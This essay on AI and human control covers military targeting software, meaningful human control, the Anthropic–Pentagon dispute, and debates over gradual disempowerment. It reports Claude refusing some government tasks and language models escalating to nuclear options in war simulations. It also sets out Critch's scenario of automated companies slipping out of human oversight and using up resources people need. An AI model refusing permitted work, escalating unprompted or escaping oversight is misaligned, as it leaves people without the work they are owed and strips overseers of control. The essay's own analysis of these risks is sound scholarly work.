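Iran came closest to turning control of a place into lasting leverage. On 18 June, the United States lifted its blockade of Iranian ports, and tankers began to pass freely, according to Associated Press' *U.S. lifts blockade of Iran and Iranian supreme leader endorses direct talks* (2026). The deal collapsed in July and the blockade resumed. In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that Washington appeared ready to accept Iranian and Omani management of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran wanted more, including compensation for war damage and an end to sanctions, according to MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026).

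By late September, the United States and Iran were each reluctant to give up their leverage first, according to officials and diplomats cited in MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran FM Says No Negotiations Since ‘Shock’ of US Midterms* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister said on 8 November that mediators hadn't travelled since the American midterm elections. By then Iran was demanding permits and fees from ships that wanted to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but it had no lasting settlement.

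Thunderbird School of Global Management's *The Next Strait of Hormuz Isn’t a Strait* (2026) argues that the greatest risks now lie in the algorithms that price and route goods rather than in physical chokepoints. It appeared in April, when the Strait of Hormuz had been closed for almost two months. Software can reroute a fleet around Africa within hours, which helps explain why the Red Sea attacks achieved so little, but it could not reroute ships out of the Gulf because the strait is the only way out by sea.

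A group that isn't needed can still get leverage from its location, but only if it can both close a route and credibly offer to reopen it, and only if going around is worse for others than giving in. The group also has to survive retaliation, and residents of a port town don't have Iran's missiles and navy. Being close to the blockage doesn't help by itself. *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that thousands of seafarers were stranded. They couldn't gain anything by refusing to sail, because most of their ships weren't moving.

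Control of even a good chokepoint gives leverage only over someone who minds the harm it can do. The American vice-president, JD Vance, blamed the war for his party's heavy defeat in the midterms, and according to Reuters' *Tankers hit in Hormuz as Iran keeps up pressure after US vote* (2026), the result prompted a stark reassessment in Washington of the war's political damage. If Vance is right, Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz put pressure on the president partly because American voters could punish him for the war, and a government that didn't face elections could have waited longer.

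## Choosing goals and approving actions: defence

The difference between approving actions and choosing goals matters a great deal in defence, where officials often answer worries about AI by promising that a human makes the final decision. In the war with Iran, American officers approved thousands of targets, but most of them did not help decide what the war was for or when it should end. Voters had no part in choosing what to bomb, though they could punish their government for the war.

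### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that people who warn about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery. The definition doesn't require power over any particular machine or person, and such power may not be enough to achieve a goal, since a farmer with full command of his fields may still go hungry if he can't cook.

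Control in this sense has four requirements:

1. **Goal-setting.** Whoever is in control must be able to choose goals, and to change or drop them later. A government that can start a bombing campaign but can't bring itself to end one is missing part of this.
2. **A working control loop.** The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting has to work at every step. An air force that counts the bombs it drops without finding out what they hit has a broken loop.
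3. **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough capacity to respond to whatever its surroundings do. The term comes from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. A heater that copes with autumn but not with a blizzard lacks it.
4. **Aligned sub-goals.** The parts must pursue goals that serve the whole. If a general promotes officers for the number of targets they hit, they may hit many that make no difference to the war.

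Control also depends on the goal. A delivery company decides where parcels go, while its drivers control only the lorries. Chin and colleagues point out that someone can control a goal without controlling its sub-goals, as a shepherd moves a herd without directing each sheep. It is also possible to control a sub-goal without controlling the larger goal. An air force may reliably destroy its targets while the government fails to turn that destruction into the result it wanted.

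Awkwardly, the definition lets anyone gain control by wanting less. If the officer in the imagined region only wants to clear his queue by lunchtime, and usually does, he is in control of that goal. So, as Chin and colleagues themselves insist, asking whether people are in control makes little sense without saying which people and which goals.

### Who writes the list

In the 1950s, the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power by looking at who got their way in open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses disputes that never start because someone has kept the question off the agenda. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no complaint to raise.

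Lukes took one of his main examples from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel dominated Gary, and Crenson concluded that its reputation alone had kept the subject off the agenda for years, with very little lobbying. Counting votes in Gary during the 1950s would not have revealed the company's power.

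Tumin and Edelmann (2025) apply these ideas to AI in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*. Software now flags patients to doctors as high-risk and ranks cases for investigators, which removes many options before anyone consciously chooses. They call this a fourth face of power, but it seems close enough to the second face to need no new name, since ranking a queue is a way of setting an agenda. They also grant that these systems always reflect earlier design choices, so some of the power belongs to whoever made those choices.

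The officer who approves targets can veto entries on a list that other people or software wrote. Suppose that software proposes 400 targets a day and the air force can strike 200. If reviewers reject 30% of the proposals, 280 remain and the air force still strikes 200. Reviewers would have to reject more than half before the number of strikes fell. Their decisions matter enormously to the people living next to a rejected target, but at lower rejection rates they don't change the pace of the campaign.

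The length of the list also affects how carefully reviewers can read each proposal. Ten reviewers who split 400 proposals and work ten hours each have 15 minutes per proposal. If the software proposes 4,000, they have 90 seconds. The list also won't include the option of pausing for a week to see whether the enemy will negotiate, however much time the reviewers have.

In *Leverage Points* (1999), the systems analyst Donella Meadows tried to rank twelve places to intervene in a system, with number 1 the most powerful. She used "leverage" for any place where a small push has a large effect, whether or not the person pushing has anything to withhold. Five of the twelve show where an officer's approval fits in.

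| Meadows's rank | Place to intervene | In a bombing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes and standards | How confident the software must be before it proposes a target |
| 9 | Delays | How long a review takes |
| 6 | Information flows | Whether reviewers learn what earlier strikes hit |
| 5 | Rules | Who must approve a strike, and which buildings are off limits |
| 3 | Goals | What the campaign is for, and when it ends |

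Meadows thought that people spend nearly all their effort on the numbers at the bottom of her list, and that changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. If the goal stays the same, the system tends to compensate for a new number. The officer who rejects a target changes even less, because he affects only one result and none of the numbers.

She warned that the order was tentative and that every item had exceptions. Numbers can matter greatly in war. If the threshold for proposing someone drops from 90% to 80% likely to be a fighter, the software's list may double. A thermostat's set-point is also a number, and it is the goal of the whole heating system. The ranking is a useful reminder to look beyond the approval button, but one still has to work out what a particular number controls.

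### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats usually discuss the officer's role as "meaningful human control". According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments generally like the idea but agree less on what it means. The United States has criticised it as subjective and vague, and it isn't part of the law of war.

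The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. For a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions:

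- **Tracking.** What the system does must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a soldier surrenders, that should stop the attack.
- **Tracing.** For whatever the system does, there must be at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts, or should accept, responsibility for the effects.

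Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so an automatic system could in principle satisfy both. In this respect, their account requires less than the usual promise of a human in the loop. Otherwise it requires much more, because a person who approves everything without understanding it may satisfy neither condition.

### Targets by the thousand

A military decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to pick out objects in drone video. It runs on Palantir software and combines intelligence with tools for planning strikes.

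The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month. The US military confirmed that it was using AI and insisted that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

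Those figures count targets but not review time, so a fast pace doesn't prove that reviews were careless. A hundred teams working in parallel could have spent over two hours on each of the first day's targets, and planners usually choose fixed targets such as airfields long before a war.

In Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), an American targeting officer told Katrina Manson that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, though signing off a target isn't the same as ordering a strike on it.

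In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his six sources, all intelligence officers, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army could require an independent examination without setting a minimum time for it.

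The Israeli army has been more open about how many targets its systems produce. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that another system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The army attacked about half of those, so reviewers could have rejected many targets without slowing the attacks.

Supporters of these systems argue that they make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, which instead rose. The software may not have caused the rise, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran,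 raised similar doubts about AI targeting.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action, so software that only recommends targets isn't covered, however much its recommendations shape the war. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the definition is in dispute.

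In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon prioritised speed. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes a passage in which the Pentagon judged moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A commander in a hurry has a reason to shorten reviews, and the directive lets officials decide what is appropriate.

### A controlled strike in an uncontrolled campaign

Suppose every target is a real missile launcher, and an officer who understands the software spends 20 minutes on each and rejects any that seem doubtful. Each strike then meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because it responds to the right reasons and someone is answerable for it.

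Suppose also that the government went to war to reopen a shipping strait. The software refills the target list every night, and the air force works through it every day. If nothing in this routine depends on whether the strait is any closer to opening, the campaign doesn't track the reason for fighting it. Tracing may fail too, because nobody who understood the likely effects chose to strike 400 targets a day for a month. The commander says he struck the targets he was given, and the engineers say they built what he ordered.

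So humans can have meaningful control over every strike without having it over the campaign. The Iran campaign isn't difficult to trace to a responsible person, since the president ordered the war and could have ended it, but it seems to have failed on tracking. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. By Chin and colleagues' account, the United States controlled the sub-goal of hitting targets but not the goal of winning.

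The software does not deserve most of the blame for this. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and American commanders in Vietnam mistook body counts for progress without AI. Long lists of targets may have made the mistake more tempting by giving leaders something they could easily count and increase.

A very small number of people also still choose the longer-term direction of the American armed forces. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level organisations that run American military operations. By December, its planners were working to deadlines set in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous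 Warfare Command*). A new command will shape for years what the military buys and how it trains.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flare of rocket engines.

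Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it was too early for radar to see a missile. He remembered thinking the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, couldn't have launched anything himself. His job was to pass a judgement up the chain of command. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have fired based on satellite warnings alone. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were unusually hostile because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than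 four weeks earlier.

Even on Podvig's view, Petrov's report mattered a great deal. If reporting an attack would have raised the chance of war by only one in a thousand, and a nuclear war would have killed 200 million people, then his report of a false alarm saved 200,000 lives on average, by the same calculation as for the shirt buyer.

Petrov's case shows that a local decision can matter to the whole world. Someone who can prevent a permanent disruption to a system affects that system's direction, even if he has no say in where it goes next. One could say that Petrov only prevented a disruption and didn't steer anything, since the Soviet Union kept the same missiles and much the same strategy afterwards. But separating prevention from steering in this way assumes that a disrupted system recovers and carries on, and the Soviet Union might not have survived a nuclear war.

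Petrov had this influence partly because few people stood between him and the leaders, and nobody had time to correct a mistake. He was also an engineer who had worked on the warning system's procedures, and he credited his civilian training for his doubts, saying his colleagues were professional soldiers used to following orders. Another officer might have reported an attack. Petrov could compare the warning with his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which a reviewer with 45 seconds and only the software's evidence can hardly do.

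He is a risky model for designing a system, though. People remember him because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a real attack would also have been trusting his own judgement over the machine. Designers can plan for independent sensors more easily than for an unusually sceptical engineer. When screens at the American early-warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack in November 1979, staff checked with radar and satellite stations and found no missiles. Someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system.

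In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement wouldn't cover Petrov's job, because his role was to warn the people who would make that decision. If software took over the job, a human could still make the final decision while knowing only what the software reported.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plans for joint command and control use AI mainly to "make sense" of incoming information and include links to nuclear command. They also describe simulations in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. These results are weak evidence of how current AI would have read five dots on a screen,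 because those models are far behind today's and a president's job differs from a warning officer's.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought in court over who sets the limits on military AI. The company had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

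That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both sides' positions. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. Pentagon officials also said they already didn't permit the two disputed uses, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*.

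Even if the uses were already forbidden, the contract mattered because the Pentagon can change its own policy at any time but would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract. The two sides were arguing more about who could change the rules later than about what the military would do that month. Meadows ranks the power to change a system's rules just above the rules themselves.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger or indispensable. About an hour before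 the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began the next day.

Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Were the company's limits a security risk? | No. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude | Yes. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes refused tasks from government users |
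| Why did the government act? | To punish a public critic | Because the company refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, two votes to one |

The judges disagreed partly about how to interpret the same facts. The California court examined Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) placed more weight on the company's ability to build refusals into its models. It also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an ongoing operation abroad. The dispute had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

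The appeals ruling puts a supplier in a difficult position. If a limit exists only in a contract, the supplier depends on the customer to keep it. Training the limit into the model can make it hold without the customer's cooperation, but a government may see it as a threat for that reason. The government has a serious argument too. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove a company's chief executive, and few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose which wars its customers may fight.

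Anthropic's leverage depended on how easily the Pentagon could replace it. Claude was the only commercial AI system approved for classified use when the dispute began, according to Fox News, so losing it hurt the Pentagon. But Hegseth could point to other suppliers that accepted his terms. Similarly, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

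Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November.

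One of the two disputed uses was a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval. The officer who approves targets could therefore keep or lose his job depending on a contract clause that two organisations negotiated by email without him.

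## The argument that local action leaves humans irrelevant

People could affect where an automated system is heading in four ways. They could hold the posts that set its goals, change it from below through their local actions, refuse to cooperate with it, or step in from outside and change the goals. An argument that people don't matter has to rule out all four. This one does it in five premises:

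1. Goals, plans and rules set a system's direction, and single operations don't.
2. Competition moves humans out of the posts that set goals, plans and rules.
3. The system absorbs people's local actions, or those actions don't add up to a common aim.
4. If people withdraw their cooperation, the system loses little.
5. No human body keeps a working power to change the goals.

Therefore humans are not strategically relevant.

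The first three premises only establish that people don't steer the system now. Strategic relevance also covers what people could do, so the conclusion needs premises 4 and 5 too. A parliament that never changes the grid plan but could rewrite it next week is relevant, and so is a union that has never gone on strike but could close a port. Premises 4 and 5 also imply that irrelevance would last, because people with neither leverage nor a reserve power have no obvious way to become relevant again.

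The argument does not need the word "competition" in premise 2. If people have left the planning posts, they are absent whether competition forced them out or they found the work dull. Competition mainly affects how long they stay away, since a company that brought them back might fall behind.

Premise 3 claims both that the system cancels whatever people do and that their actions lack a common aim. Only the first claim supports the conclusion that people are irrelevant, because a system's direction can still depend on actions that lack a common aim, much as a harvest depends on the weather. The factories that learned to use less tin never meant to close a mine, yet mine owners have to forecast what factories will buy. People without a common aim can't choose a direction, but they can still be relevant as long as they have money to spend. The argument therefore depends on absorption, the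 cancelling of people's actions, which is close to complete for a power grid's frequency but much less consistent in planning and markets.

### The production web

The best-known defence of premise 2 is a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In it, companies buy software that advises managers, then find that it can manage the staff directly. Companies that hold back from automating lose business. The mostly automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another until, as a group, they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web.

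At first people benefit, because the companies give their workers generous payoffs and sell goods very cheaply. This also makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

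Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In a third, banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries attract business with looser rules, and the stricter countries have to relax theirs or decline in importance. All the versions end the same way, and Critch calls a process like this "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps.

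His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group eats. Talking the whole group into another restaurant can even be easier than talking one person out of going.

Critch describes competition as a control loop that favours faster production and weeds out slower production. In the thermostat analogy, a chief executive who slows her company down is opening a window, though she seems to control the dial. If Critch is right, competition absorbs even the decisions of people in planning posts, so keeping humans in those posts wouldn't help much.

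How far he is right depends on who is available to fill the roles. In another of his stories, two countries threaten to answer any attack with annihilation, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone. It makes no difference whether software or people decide to retaliate, because the people have public orders to do so. Petrov's response to a false alarm in 1983 shows how this can fail, since he didn't treat the warning as his training suggested. A process has the same result whoever carries it out only if everyone likely to get the job would do much the same thing. Competition makes that more likely by replacing people who behave differently, but this takes time.

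The production web is also a problem for premise 1. Critch describes its companies' real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters, which training shaped to produce profitable habits. The companies have no written goal that somebody could find and change. If direction emerges from millions of operations in this way, ordinary people's approvals and complaints might shape it too, as training data. A defender of premise 1 can reply that whoever designs the training decides which approvals and complaints count. That seems right while someone is still designing the training, but in Critch's story the software eventually upgrades itself.

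### Christiano's reply and Critch's answer

Paul Christiano, who had published his own scenario of lost influence two years earlier, objected that the story relies on companies whose AI doesn't do what the shareholders want. He argued that competition explains why companies produce so much, but not who benefits. A company that faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade and invest as hard as it could, but it would then pay them the proceeds or spend the money as they wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to supply them as it did to build factories. An automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board.

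Christiano also thought a company would give up very little growth by serving human values. He saw more danger in wars and insecure property rights, which people, or machines acting for them, could try to prevent by treaty.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that competition reduces it. In his version, the automated chief executive obeys its owners throughout. It starts by checking regularly with the board, but the meetings make the company slow, so the board tells it to skip them. It warns that it will serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board would prefer every company to slow down, but the boards never agree to do so, partly because antitrust law discourages such deals.

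He illustrated the danger of treating nearly perfect as perfect with some arithmetic. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which is zero for practical purposes. This is a fair warning about long chains of delegation, although it assumes that each shortfall multiplies the last and that nobody corrects any of them. A board that reviews the results every year might correct quite a lot.

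Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about how much growth a company gives up by staying answerable to people. Suppose two companies start the same size, and one grows faster because it consults no one. If they grow at 10% and 9% a year, the slower one still has 39% of their combined size after 50 years. If they grow at 30% and 20%, it has less than 2%. Christiano's view resembles the first case. Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he thought that ignoring them could give a company a large advantage early on, as in the second case.

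Even in the second case, the slower company is about 9,000 times its original size, so its owners are not poor. But they have lost most of their influence over what the economy builds, which is the subject of premise 2. Neither man estimated the growth penalty, and their disagreement can't be settled without an estimate.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic gives some indication of how much room competition leaves AI companies to slow down. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment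 and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate a smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which they think is a slight underestimate. About 5 to 7% of the delay therefore remains, as if a feedback loop with a gain of between 13 and 20 were cancelling the rest.

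The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to study a related measure, a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model in its own research. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A pretraining delay probably does little for a similar reason, because people and existing models can keep running experiments and improving the recipe for January.

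The project's wider model assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model projects that computing power will grow about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress. It also assumes that AI gets steadily better at choosing worthwhile experiments, by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin built a variant in which the hard-to-check part of that judgement improves at only a sixth of that rate. In this variant, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

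The model has also been far off. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. The figure of 2 to 3 days is therefore a reasonable guess from people who have thought hard about the problem, but it could change a good deal.

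Anthropic's own continuing research is enough to explain why so little of the delay gets through, even if no rival overtakes the company, so the estimate doesn't prove that competition makes restraint useless. It supports premise 3, which concerns absorption, much more than premise 2. Other measures do much better in the project's modelling, according to Lifland's figures and an estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

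| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| At most 15% of computing power for research on more capable AI | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

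The rows don't measure exactly the same thing, and the last three assume that the control stays in force for much longer than six weeks. Still, they suggest that the people in charge of AI development have much stronger controls available than the one Anthropic used. For now, premise 2 is false of the AI industry itself, because people still hold the posts with authority over when and how to train the next model.

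It is less clear whether competition would let them use the stronger controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He also believes good practices can spread through competition. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company has to stay near the front to set such an example, and that staying there encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

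Many people in the industry say they want to go slower. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make that possible. Their position looks much like that of the boards in Critch's story, each waiting for a bargain with the others. But a bargain may be easier to reach than the story suggests. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company pause first and resume if the others don't follow, so it risks only a limited amount of time. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

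Premise 2 will look weaker if Anthropic starts training in January, keeps its position and sees a rival adopt a similar delay, and stronger if Anthropic loses customers and never delays training again. Only a few days have passed since the announcement, so neither outcome has had time to happen.

### Owners, leaders and everyone else

The most direct objection to premises 2 and 5 is that some humans will keep the upper levels because they own them or hold office there. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, makes this case in detail. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the humans who own capital still receive income from it. Competition gives them no reason to hand over ownership, since a person can let an AI invest her money without supervision and still own the proceeds. If AIs did earn wages, companies could easily make more AIs,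 which would drive those wages down, and governments could tax what was left.

The notes apply the same reasoning to the state. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If AI does what its users want, these people will have truthful, extremely capable advisers who can warn them if they are about to lose control. It is hard to see why so few people would compete so viciously that all of them lost.

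*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that they are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be stable. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while one who races alone gains 5. If racing once means that the other never holds back again, holding back pays as long as

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

where p is the chance of another round. This works out at p ≥ 1/2. So the leaders can cooperate if the game is likely to go on, but not if one of them expects to win it for good in the next round. People who think that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others believe they are in the second situation. The objection is thus weakest in the kind of race that worries people most.

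Ownership may also give people less control than it appears to. Christiano's investors still own their shares while their advisers mislead them about how the money is used. The notes don't really dispute this, but they claim that such cases require misaligned AI. They also claim that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of every human is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

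Concentrated power leaves most people where the argument said they would be. "Humans are not strategically relevant" can mean three different things:

- **No individual matters.** No one person's choice, taken alone, changes the direction.
- **Most people do not matter.** The direction would be the same whatever the great majority did together.
- **No human matters.** The direction would be the same whatever any group of humans did.

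The first can be true while the second is false, as with voters in a national election. Now suppose that thirty people own all the important AI companies and settle everything by majority vote. They clearly matter as a group, so the third claim is false. But usually none of the thirty is decisive, and the other eight billion people have no say at all, so the first two claims survive. (A single ruler would refute the first claim as well, though that wouldn't be much comfort to his subjects.)

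The objection about owners and leaders therefore works only against the third claim. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this, and expects only a small fraction of humans to own significant capital. Likewise, a human made the decision behind Anthropic's delay, but that doesn't mean most people had any influence on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but objects to trusting him, or the industry, with the decision.

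The second claim is false only if many people hold some power collectively. Elections are the most obvious way they could, since a legislature can change the rules for grids, ports and AI companies without understanding each operation. Premise 5 is plainly false in a country where elections still work this way. It is unclear how long they would keep working this way after a government stopped needing its voters' labour and taxes.

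### What a faithful delegate can do

Another objection is that people will leave the upper levels, but that this doesn't matter. People can have control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, without doing the work themselves. An AI that knew the views of the saver in the imagined region could vote on her behalf at every company she partly owns. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. It compares keeping humans in charge once such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

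A ten-year-old with good parents gets food, schooling and affection, but she doesn't decide where the family lives. AI could look after people in the same way and leave them with no say over anything. None of the five premises is that people would suffer, so the conclusion could be true even if they were very comfortable. They would be relying on the AI's goodwill.

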